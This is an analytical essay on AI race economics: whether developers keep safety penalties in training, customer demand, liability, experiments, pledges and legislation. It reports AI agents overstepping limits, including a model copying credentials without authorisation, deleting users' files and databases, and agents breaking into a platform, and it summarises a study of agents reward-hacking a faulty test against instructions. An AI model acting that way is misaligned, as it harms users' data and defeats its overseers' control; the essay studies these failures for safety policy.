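With κ = 0.05 and *v* = 0.03, a developer that drops its penalty alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 53.0%. If customers were indifferent, its chance would rise to 57.4%. At η = 0.8 and *m* = 6, customers' preference lowers the threshold from 10.4% to about 4.5%. If *v* exceeds κ, dropping the penalty puts a developer at a disadvantage, so it keeps the penalty however small *p* is.

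This depends on customers noticing the difference. If only a third of them do, *v* averages 0.01 and the threshold is about 8.5%. A developer may also satisfy customers with software that blocks dangerous commands, so that they stop marking the agent down. The threshold would then return to 10.4%, even though customers still cared just as much about their files.

### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

In July 2026, OpenAI's customers experienced the kind of harm that an impact penalty is meant to prevent. OpenAI had disclosed in the GPT-5.6 system card, released on July 9, that the new model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Besides the case of the wrong virtual machines, the card described how the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation to keep a job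 running. OpenAI suspected that part of the cause was Sol's greater persistence, which also helps an agent finish difficult tasks.

Reports of lost data followed within days. According to Vaughan, the chief executive Matt Shumer reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a live product's database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that for one of three affected developers, the damage began after Sol had completed the task.

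Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had investigated "a handful of reports". In the most common case, users had given the agent full access to their computer, with the sandbox and automatic review switched off. The agent tried to change the user's home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, but deleted the home folder by mistake.

OpenAI changed the product first. The Decoder reports that the company said such deletions shouldn't happen even with the protections off, and that it began adding safeguards and steering users toward safer settings. Vaughan reports that an update on July 16 let OpenAI's coding tool recognise more forms of forced deletion.

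The changes to training appeared in the next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes improvements ranging from the choice of training data to how OpenAI graded the model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy on when an agent must ask the user first. The card also confirms that OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions.

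OpenAI then compared the models on office tasks designed to induce mistakes. The table shows the share of attempts with each kind of bad outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no confirmation policy | Astra, no confirmation policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
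| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Without the confirmation policy, Astra was far more restrained. But customers get the policy by default, and with it neither model took any destructive actions in these tests. A customer using the default settings might therefore have seen no improvement in this respect, and would have had little reason to pay for the training behind it. Product safeguards can fail, however. Vaughan describes a case in April in which OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved a command that deleted a user's entire project. The agent had wrongly decided that the old code was no longer needed.

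OpenAI evidently expects some customers to value restraint. When it announced Astra, it advertised that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test where Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. On a launch page aimed at businesses, it says it trained Astra to respect safety and security boundaries. This suggests that *v* is above zero for at least some buyers.

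It's harder to tell whether the deletions caused the change in training. Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI designed one of Astra's tests in response. Some of the training may also have begun before customers complained. The complaints aren't enough to estimate *v*, which would require evidence that customers left or paid less. Some of those who lost files had switched off protections that would have interrupted the agent, so they may have valued autonomy more than restraint until something went wrong.

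### Which penalties customers can value

Customers have good reason to value an impact penalty that protects their own files and databases, but less reason to value one that protects other people. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the obvious way to do a favour broke an absent team's software. If an agent without the penalty gets the work done faster by harming someone else, the customer may prefer it, which would make *v* negative. At *v* = −0.02 and κ = 0.05, the threshold rises to 13.7%. A company buying agents for all its teams would bear more of the harm than a single team would, so it should value the penalty more.

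Customers who pay by the token can value a budget penalty directly, because they see its effect in their bills. They may care less about permissions, since an unneeded permission does no harm until the agent misuses it. A developer that charges by the token also earns more when its agents use more tokens, although customers can switch to a rival that does the same work for less.

Interruption rehearsal has some commercial value, since a customer who presses stop wants the agent to stop. A bank or hospital might insist on proof that it will. But leading models already obey almost every verified stop request in tests, so customers would rarely notice an improvement. They also have little reason to pay for protection against a future agent that tries to avoid shutdown. In Gan's scenario, each lab takes into account a third of the danger it adds. A customer would consider only the harm to itself,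 and its purchase would hardly affect the overall danger. So even customers who feared a disaster might buy the more capable agent and hope others chose the safer one.

### Liability and insurance

Legal liability can make developers pay for harm that customers ignore. Without it, a developer loses nothing from an accident that hurts outsiders but leaves its business intact, so it would drop the penalty for any gain in performance. If it must pay damages, then in the keep-or-drop game with κ = 0.05 and indifferent customers, it keeps the penalty when the expected damages from dropping it are at least 10.4% of the value of winning. If winning is worth $10 billion, that is about $1 billion. Compensation for a few deleted home folders would be far less, so for accidents of that size the loss of customers probably matters more than the law.

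Setting damages equal to the full social harm is not always best. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer also fails to capture the benefits of a safe technology to consumers. In their single-firm model, the right level is

liability = harm to society ÷ (1 + consumers' benefit)

with everything measured relative to the developer's profit from a safe technology. If consumers gain as much as the developer earns and an accident does harm worth 20 times that profit, liability should be 10 times the profit. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, since it would bear all the harm but receive only half the benefit. With two firms, liability alone may not be enough, because each still gains by releasing first. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct regulation may then be justified.

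Liability works least well for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no court to order payment. Developers may not be more cautious when the shared disaster would be worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, so its size cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. Its size does matter in the keep-or-drop game, where a developer's own safety penalty changes the chance of disaster. In both models, a loss that falls only on the responsible developer would give it another reason for restraint.

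Insurance could turn some of these uncertain future costs into a bill that a developer pays now. Suppose an insurer charges the winner an extra 4% of the value of winning if that developer trained its agent without the penalty. At κ = 0.05, developers would then keep the penalty if it prevented at least a 6.4% chance of disaster, down from 10.4% without the charge. The insurer would need to find out how the developer had trained the agent, perhaps by making an audit a condition of cover. It could use past claims to price the risk of deleted files, but it would have no past claims for an agent that resists shutdown. If the policy limited the payout, the premium would also not reflect the full losses from the worst outcomes.

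The break-in harmed Hugging Face, which was not the customer in that test, so customer demand would have given OpenAI little reason to prevent it. If a court made a developer pay for such harm, every developer would have reason to expect larger damages for similar failures. A lawsuit might also require the developer to produce records of how it trained its agents, which customers don't normally see.

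## How people and language models play the race in experiments

Every model so far assumes that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the leading AI companies to check this, but researchers have had paid volunteers and language models play a simplified race in which they choose between safe and unsafe development. The studies did not test dropping a restraint penalty specifically, so treating an unsafe move as that choice is an extrapolation.

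### The rules of the game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played the role of a company racing an anonymous stranger for "technological supremacy". They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

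In each round, both players choose at the same time. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knows which round will be the last. Each round also pays a small income, in units worth 2 pence:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
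| **You play unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, or splits them in a tie. A winner who has played unsafe may lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faces no risk of a setback. Both players see the other's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round.

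Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always play safe earn 59 units each, or £1.18. Two who always play unsafe earn an average of 61.2 units each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27.2 when it is 60% and 6.8 when it is 90%. A pair therefore earns slightly more by playing unsafe than by playing safe at 10%, and much less at 60% or 90%.

### Little response to the danger

From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time whether it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Before the race, each participant also chose among gambles of increasing risk, and these choices didn't predict who would play unsafe.

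The higher rate at 10% risk may not be a response to lower danger, because the researchers ran that version later and with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the group at 60% risk and 43% at 90% risk. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

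In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Fernández Domingos and Han compared people's choices with their evolutionary model, in which players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. The available strategies include the copying strategies described earlier. If players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. To match people's behaviour more closely, they had to weaken this response greatly. In the fitted version, a player who compares strategies with someone earning 50 units more switches only 62% of the time.

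The keep-or-drop game has a similarly sharp switch. At κ = 0.05, both developers drop a penalty that prevents a 10% chance of disaster but keep one that prevents a 13% chance. If developers responded to danger as loosely as these participants did, some would drop penalties well worth keeping, and others would keep penalties that put them at a disadvantage.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

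People responded more to each other than to the risk. Suppose a player who just played safe has a 50% chance of playing unsafe next if the rival also played safe. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that this chance would rise to 65% if the rival had played unsafe.

Some of this may not be copying, because two people who both like taking risks will often play unsafe one after the other even if they ignore each other. When the analysis accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, the same comparison showed a smaller rise, from 50% to 57%, which was just short of statistical significance. That analysis could also understate copying, because a pair may reach a high level of unsafe play by copying each other from the start.

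The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, rests on weaker evidence. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of unsafe play to 57%. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, which makes chance findings more likely.

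The direction of the result agrees with the keep-or-drop game, in which a developer that is behind drops some penalties that the leader would keep. A developer that has fallen behind is therefore the most likely to drop a penalty, and the experiment suggests that rivals that saw this would be more likely, but not certain, to drop one too. If developers copied as strongly as these players did, a developer with a 20% chance of dropping its penalty would have a 25% to 31% chance after seeing a rival drop one.

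Developers can see their position on any leaderboard even when rivals train in secret, but they can copy a dropped penalty only if they learn about it. If one developer secretly drops a penalty and its scores improve, its rival falls behind and may drop its own penalty without learning what caused the gap.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven language models each played the two-player game against a copy of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano played unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%. Claude Opus 5 (33%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and GPT-5 nano (17%) played unsafe less often, and the three Gemini models did so more often (73% to 83%). The table shows how often five of the models played unsafe at each level of maximum risk, compared with people and the evolutionary model.

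| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model, strong response to earnings | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Of these five, only the Gemini models became steadily safer as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 responded even more sharply, playing unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also played safe at 60%. If so, it chose the better option for the pair at every risk level. But it played against a copy of itself, so it never faced an opponent that would exploit its safe play.

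Players with similar rates of unsafe play could behave quite differently. GPT-5.4 nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. The rival's last move was the best predictor for people, and also for Claude Sonnet 5, which played unsafe much less often. GPT-5 nano's choices depended mostly on how far ahead or behind it was. A statistical model that used the risk level, the round, the gap between the players and both players' last moves still predicted people's next move correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

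A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 17% of questions about expected earnings. Prompts that described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave. They would matter more directly if developers let language models choose training settings.

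### Races with more than two companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5 nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4 nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate of unsafe play rose or fell steadily as the number of companies increased.

Adding companies also reduced what each one earned by playing safe. The companies share 4 units of income each round, and each safe company pays 1 unit for its precautions. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 unit per round in a game with two companies, earns nothing in a game with four, and loses 0.2 units in a game with five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having more rivals from the effect of lower earnings.

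GPT-5 nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. Ties could explain this gap without any effect of falling behind. Companies tied for first count as leaders, and all companies are tied when they all stay safe, so cautious races would lower the leaders' average even if position made no difference. With prompts describing a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, to 63% for leaders and 50% for companies in last place, probably because companies that had already played unsafe had moved ahead. GPT-5.4 nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

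### A controlled test of copying

The race experiments didn't control what each player saw its rival do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, controlled what AI agents saw their teammates do. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when they hadn't seen a cheat that had been accepted, and 86% cheated after seeing one from a teammate. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

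When the team's record also showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. By analogy, forcing a developer to restore its penalty might discourage some rivals from dropping theirs, but others could still do so.

However, the agents were teammates, and rivals may respond differently. The agents also learned from the cheat how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. A developer already knows how to set a penalty's weight to zero, so it would learn only that a rival had done so and what happened afterwards. Vaid's figures therefore probably overstate how readily developers would copy each other.

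### From paid volunteers to company boards

AI companies compete for billions of dollars, while the volunteers could win a few pounds. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, review earlier experiments and conclude that larger stakes usually made little difference, at least up to a few weeks' wages. But in their own experiments, people cooperated less at higher stakes when each person made decisions at several stakes. Of those who refused to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with 1,500 yen at stake, 75% cooperated when the stake was 300 yen. Similarly, a developer whose safety penalties reduce performance by different amounts might keep the ones that barely reduce it, feel that it had acted responsibly, and drop the ones that reduce it most.

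Boards also decide as groups, which may favour restraint. Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that two-person teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and cooperated more stably. Their players could see exactly what the other side had done, but developers usually can't see what rivals have done with their safety penalties.

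The volunteers were strangers who raced each other once. Developers compete again with every new model and have reputations to protect, so they have more reason to hold back. But they may distrust particular rivals, which would make losing to them seem worse.

The most important difference is who suffers from a setback. In the experiment, only a winner can suffer one, so losing protects a player. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who does the same earns 6.8 units on average. One who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and earns 16.6. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings, finishing behind would earn only about 1.7 units on average, and the player would do better by always playing unsafe too. Developers who share the risk of a disaster could therefore be more likely than the experiment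 suggests to drop a safety penalty when a rival does. But people might also take more care when their choices endanger others.

Role-playing games come closer to the situation of company boards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Small teams play AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and everyone can lose if one team deploys an unsafe system. In at least ten sessions, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. As they approached the most advanced AI, they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to persuade governments to fund or coordinate it, to avoid paying for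 it alone.

These findings are the reflections of three facilitators who helped design the game and decided the results of many moves. Because they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, the racing is partly built in. But the rules did not require companies to put off safety work or to ask others to share its cost. Those choices are better evidence than the racing of how informed people respond to competition, even when everyone could lose.

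## Pledges, agreements and rules that bind every competitor

The companies in Intelligence Rising tried to get governments to coordinate safety so that none of them had to bear the burden alone. More than 1,100 employees of real frontier AI companies made a similar request in July 2026, when they signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry could stop the work itself. Based on the race models, action by one company alone would probably help, but much less than a rule that also bound its rivals.

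### What one company can do alone

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

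The effect on the whole field is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals continue their work.

The delay could put the company itself at a serious disadvantage. If performance rises by 0.01 a week, as in the earlier illustration, a six-week delay corresponds to a κ of 0.06. With enmity of 0.8 and decisiveness of 6, a developer with an evenly matched rival that didn't delay would gain by delaying only if the delay made its own system at least 14.8 percentage points less likely to cause a disaster.

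Gan calculates the effect of one lab's restraint in the scenario described earlier, where three racing labs each spend half their compute on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. One lab cuts capability research to a fixed share of its compute, and the other two then choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do | Share of the full reduction achieved alone |
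|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little in every row, but this depends on the size of the prize. When one lab holds back, each rival's chance of winning rises. Extra speed may then improve a rival's odds by more, because speed affects the odds most when they are near even. But the rival also expects to earn more, so the same improvement in its odds raises its expected earnings by a smaller proportion. When three labs compete and the restraint is small, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a losing lab keeps. With a smaller prize, they speed up.

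The keep-or-drop game gives a similar result for a penalty. If three equal developers have dropped a penalty with κ = 0.05 and one of them restores it, that developer wins 27% of the time, so it removes 27% of the risk. The match with Gan's first row is a coincidence, but in both models the basic limit is that a careful developer can't make its rivals' systems safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company's example can change its rivals' behaviour. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says that other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. In the keep-or-drop game, recruits' preference for responsible practices works like customers' preference for a safer agent, *v*, which offsets some of the loss in capability. Researchers may be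 better placed than customers to reward a company for keeping a penalty, since they can learn from the inside how it trains its agents.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this is a good trade-off. Anthropic's example encourages rivals to copy its safety practices, but its progress also encourages them to build more powerful AI, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Job candidates might also praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field.

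OpenAI's pauses had a different cause. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Such an incident can raise a developer's estimate of *p* or remind it of the private harm it might suffer. Either makes restraint more attractive, even without a promise from a rival, but the effect may fade once the developer thinks it has fixed the fault.

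After the August slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes were a good first step. He also wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Predictability matters in a repeated game because a rival can respond only to a policy it understands. A company that pauses after its own incidents gives rivals little idea of what it will do with the next generation of models.

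Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct that comes closer to a policy on penalties. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Interruption rehearsal would be one way to train for this. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

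A pledge like this can help when both outcomes are stable. At κ = 0.05 and *p* = 11%, for example, a rival needs to be 63% confident that its competitor will keep the safety penalty before it keeps its own, and a credible pledge could give it that confidence. At *p* = 8%, no pledge would be enough in a single race.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some company policies explicitly make their requirements depend on what competitors do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.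 In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may have changed since.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. That reasoning holds if any careless developer can cause the disaster, but not in the keep-or-drop game, where a developer that keeps its penalty still prevents a disaster in the races it wins.

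In the repeated game, a conditional clause is a public version of the trigger strategy. Rivals know they will lose any advantage they gain by dropping a safeguard, which can deter them from dropping it. The clause also means the developer doesn't have to keep a burdensome penalty indefinitely while a rival ignores it.

The promise to stay safer than the rival makes the clause less reckless, but also a weaker deterrent. Suppose a rival drops a penalty with κ = 0.05 that prevents an 8% chance of disaster, and the other developer responds by halving its own. Assume half a penalty gives half the protection and loses half as much capability. Restraint then holds with a detection lag of up to three generations, compared with six if the developer responds by dropping its whole penalty. At κ = 0.20, the half-response doesn't deter at all, because the rival can expect 0.662 per generation even after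 the response, more than the 0.600 it expected when both kept the penalty.

The requirement to confirm that the risks have changed similarly prevents false alarms but adds to the detection lag. Developers can wait for good evidence when a penalty reduces capability slightly, but not when it reduces it a lot. OpenAI's clause also refers to a rival's release, so a penalty dropped during training wouldn't trigger it until the agent was on the market.

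### The White House accord

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It asks each company to establish four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
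- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). As Gan notes, the text sets no penalties for breaking it and does not require companies to publish audit results. It says that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

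The auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure that their tools don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An impact penalty could help a company meet the second commitment. But if a designer decides that its agent should finish tasks quickly and stops penalising side effects, the agent may still work as intended, so an audit against the designer's intentions can't show that the designer has become less cautious.

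Even if auditors found that a company had dropped a penalty, its rivals might not learn of it. The accord could therefore reduce *p* by helping companies notice faults, but barely change the detection lag. Publishing a short statement of which restraint penalties each company used, confirmed by its auditor, would do more to keep rivals restrained.

Gan's main criticism is that the accord does not address how fast companies develop AI. Gan estimates the most that its audits might achieve by supposing that they make every lab raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. The chance would be 4.1% with the same safety share and a common rule on research speed.

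Gan also considers audits that make safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, this would cut the risk from 75% to 63%. But in another case of risk compensation, the labs speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%.

The 53.6% figure probably overstates how much labs would speed up. With 25% of compute on safety and 75% on research, none is left to serve customers, so a company that needed revenue would have to stop sooner. But the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% is large enough that the basic point probably still holds in a scenario this dangerous.

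A restraint penalty also differs from Gan's safety research. If every company had to keep an impact penalty, none would gain from dropping it, even with no limit on how fast they developed AI. The benefit would last as long as companies didn't use the lower accident rate to justify much riskier deployment.

### Competition law

Companies that agree on safety may face legal trouble for it. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

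The accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, which raises a related antitrust issue. Gan notes that US law judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a rule of reason, under which a court weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating standards for safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

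By that logic, some restraint penalties would be easier to defend than others. An agreement to train agents not to delete other people's files looks like an ordinary safety standard, but one to limit how many tokens agents use could look like a restriction on output, especially if customers would pay for more. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government rule would reduce the antitrust risk, since each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

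### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause leaves developers free to train as they like and makes winning less valuable. If the winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize, and developers regard those donations as *d* times as bad as a disaster, the model of Bova and colleagues replaces enmity with

effective enmity = η(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

In the earlier example, with τ = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, the clause lowered the threshold at κ = 0.05 to 6.5%. Developers would then keep a penalty that prevents an 8% chance of disaster, whereas without the clause they would drop it.

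The developers would also have a reason to sign, because before the race each expects 0.600 under the clause, compared with 0.552 if both drop the penalty. Under the clause both keep the penalty. The winner gets 0.8, which is the 0.5 it keeps plus the 0.3 it values in the donations, and the loser gets 0.4. In this example, two equal developers gain by signing as long as they regard the donations as less than about half as bad as a disaster. If they regarded the money as wasted, they would do better without the clause, even with the higher risk.

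Developers might still hope to benefit from a clause that committed only their rivals to giving up profits. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that nobody gives up profits alone, though one refusal can then stop the whole agreement. In their model, firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a winner with extremely powerful AI might be able to obstruct any attempt to collect the money it owes.

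The nearest example among leading developers was a profit cap that bound only OpenAI. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

### Bills and existing duties

The US federal government began with voluntary review in June 2026, when an executive order invited developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls the order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date. The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, so they give rivals no more reason to trust each other. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

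Members of Congress have proposed going further. In June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title covered frontier AI governance. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main proposals as of early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table below applies the keep-or-drop game to these proposals.

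| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Likely effect on a restraint penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could expose dangerous behaviour, but developers could still drop the penalty |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Dropping the penalty could lose a developer its whole market if reviewers detected the effects |
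| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on capability growth | Detection during training becomes possible, and some shared harm becomes private |

Amodei's five principles for legislation overlap with these proposals. They include required risk assessments, auditing, evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Of these measures, evaluators with employee-level access would be the most useful for enforcing a safety penalty, because they could see the training reward before a model is released. They would help rivals detect a dropped penalty sooner only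 if the law let the evaluators report what they found.

Existing laws regulate training less directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it requires the confidential training documentation described earlier, but it lets providers choose their methods. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers don't have to include a restraint penalty in the framework, but if a developer did, the law would make that voluntary pledge enforceable, and rivals would learn within weeks if the developer withdrew it.

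To deter violations, fines also have to outweigh the gain from dropping a penalty. At κ = 0.05, a developer that is the only one to drop a penalty wins an extra 7.44% of races, each worth 0.8 of the value of winning. If winning is worth $10 billion, dropping a penalty that prevents almost no harm gains the developer about $600 million on average. The fine would have to be at least that large if every violator were caught, and twice as large if inspectors caught only half. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

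### What a rule on penalties could require

A legislator could require developers to include a particular term in the reward, or require the finished agent to behave in a particular way. An inspector could check the first requirement directly in the training, but a developer could meet it without restraining its agent.

Suppose a rule requires an impact weight, *a*, of at least 0.6. In the original example of eight attempts to fix a bug, this weight was just enough to discourage the attempt that wiped a directory. A developer could keep that weight and double the reward for passing the tests from 1 to 2. The destructive attempt would then score 1.4 against a group average of 0.925, so training would reinforce the deletion again. To prevent this, the rule would have to set the size of the penalty relative to the task reward. Even then, a developer could define impact so narrowly that few actions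 counted.

Developers could also follow a rule on interruption rehearsal in name only. A developer might include the required penalty for resisting a stop request but rarely interrupt the agent, or use only requests that are easy to recognise as rehearsals. It might also train the agent properly and then add a stage that rewards only finished tasks. A useful rule would therefore have to cover the training episodes and any later training as well as the reward formula.

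Such detail could also make safety more expensive. If a developer found a cheaper way to prevent destructive actions, perhaps by training on better examples, a rule requiring a reward term would force it to keep the old method. Google DeepMind found that Gemini's safety properties came largely from supervised fine-tuning, which suggests this could happen.

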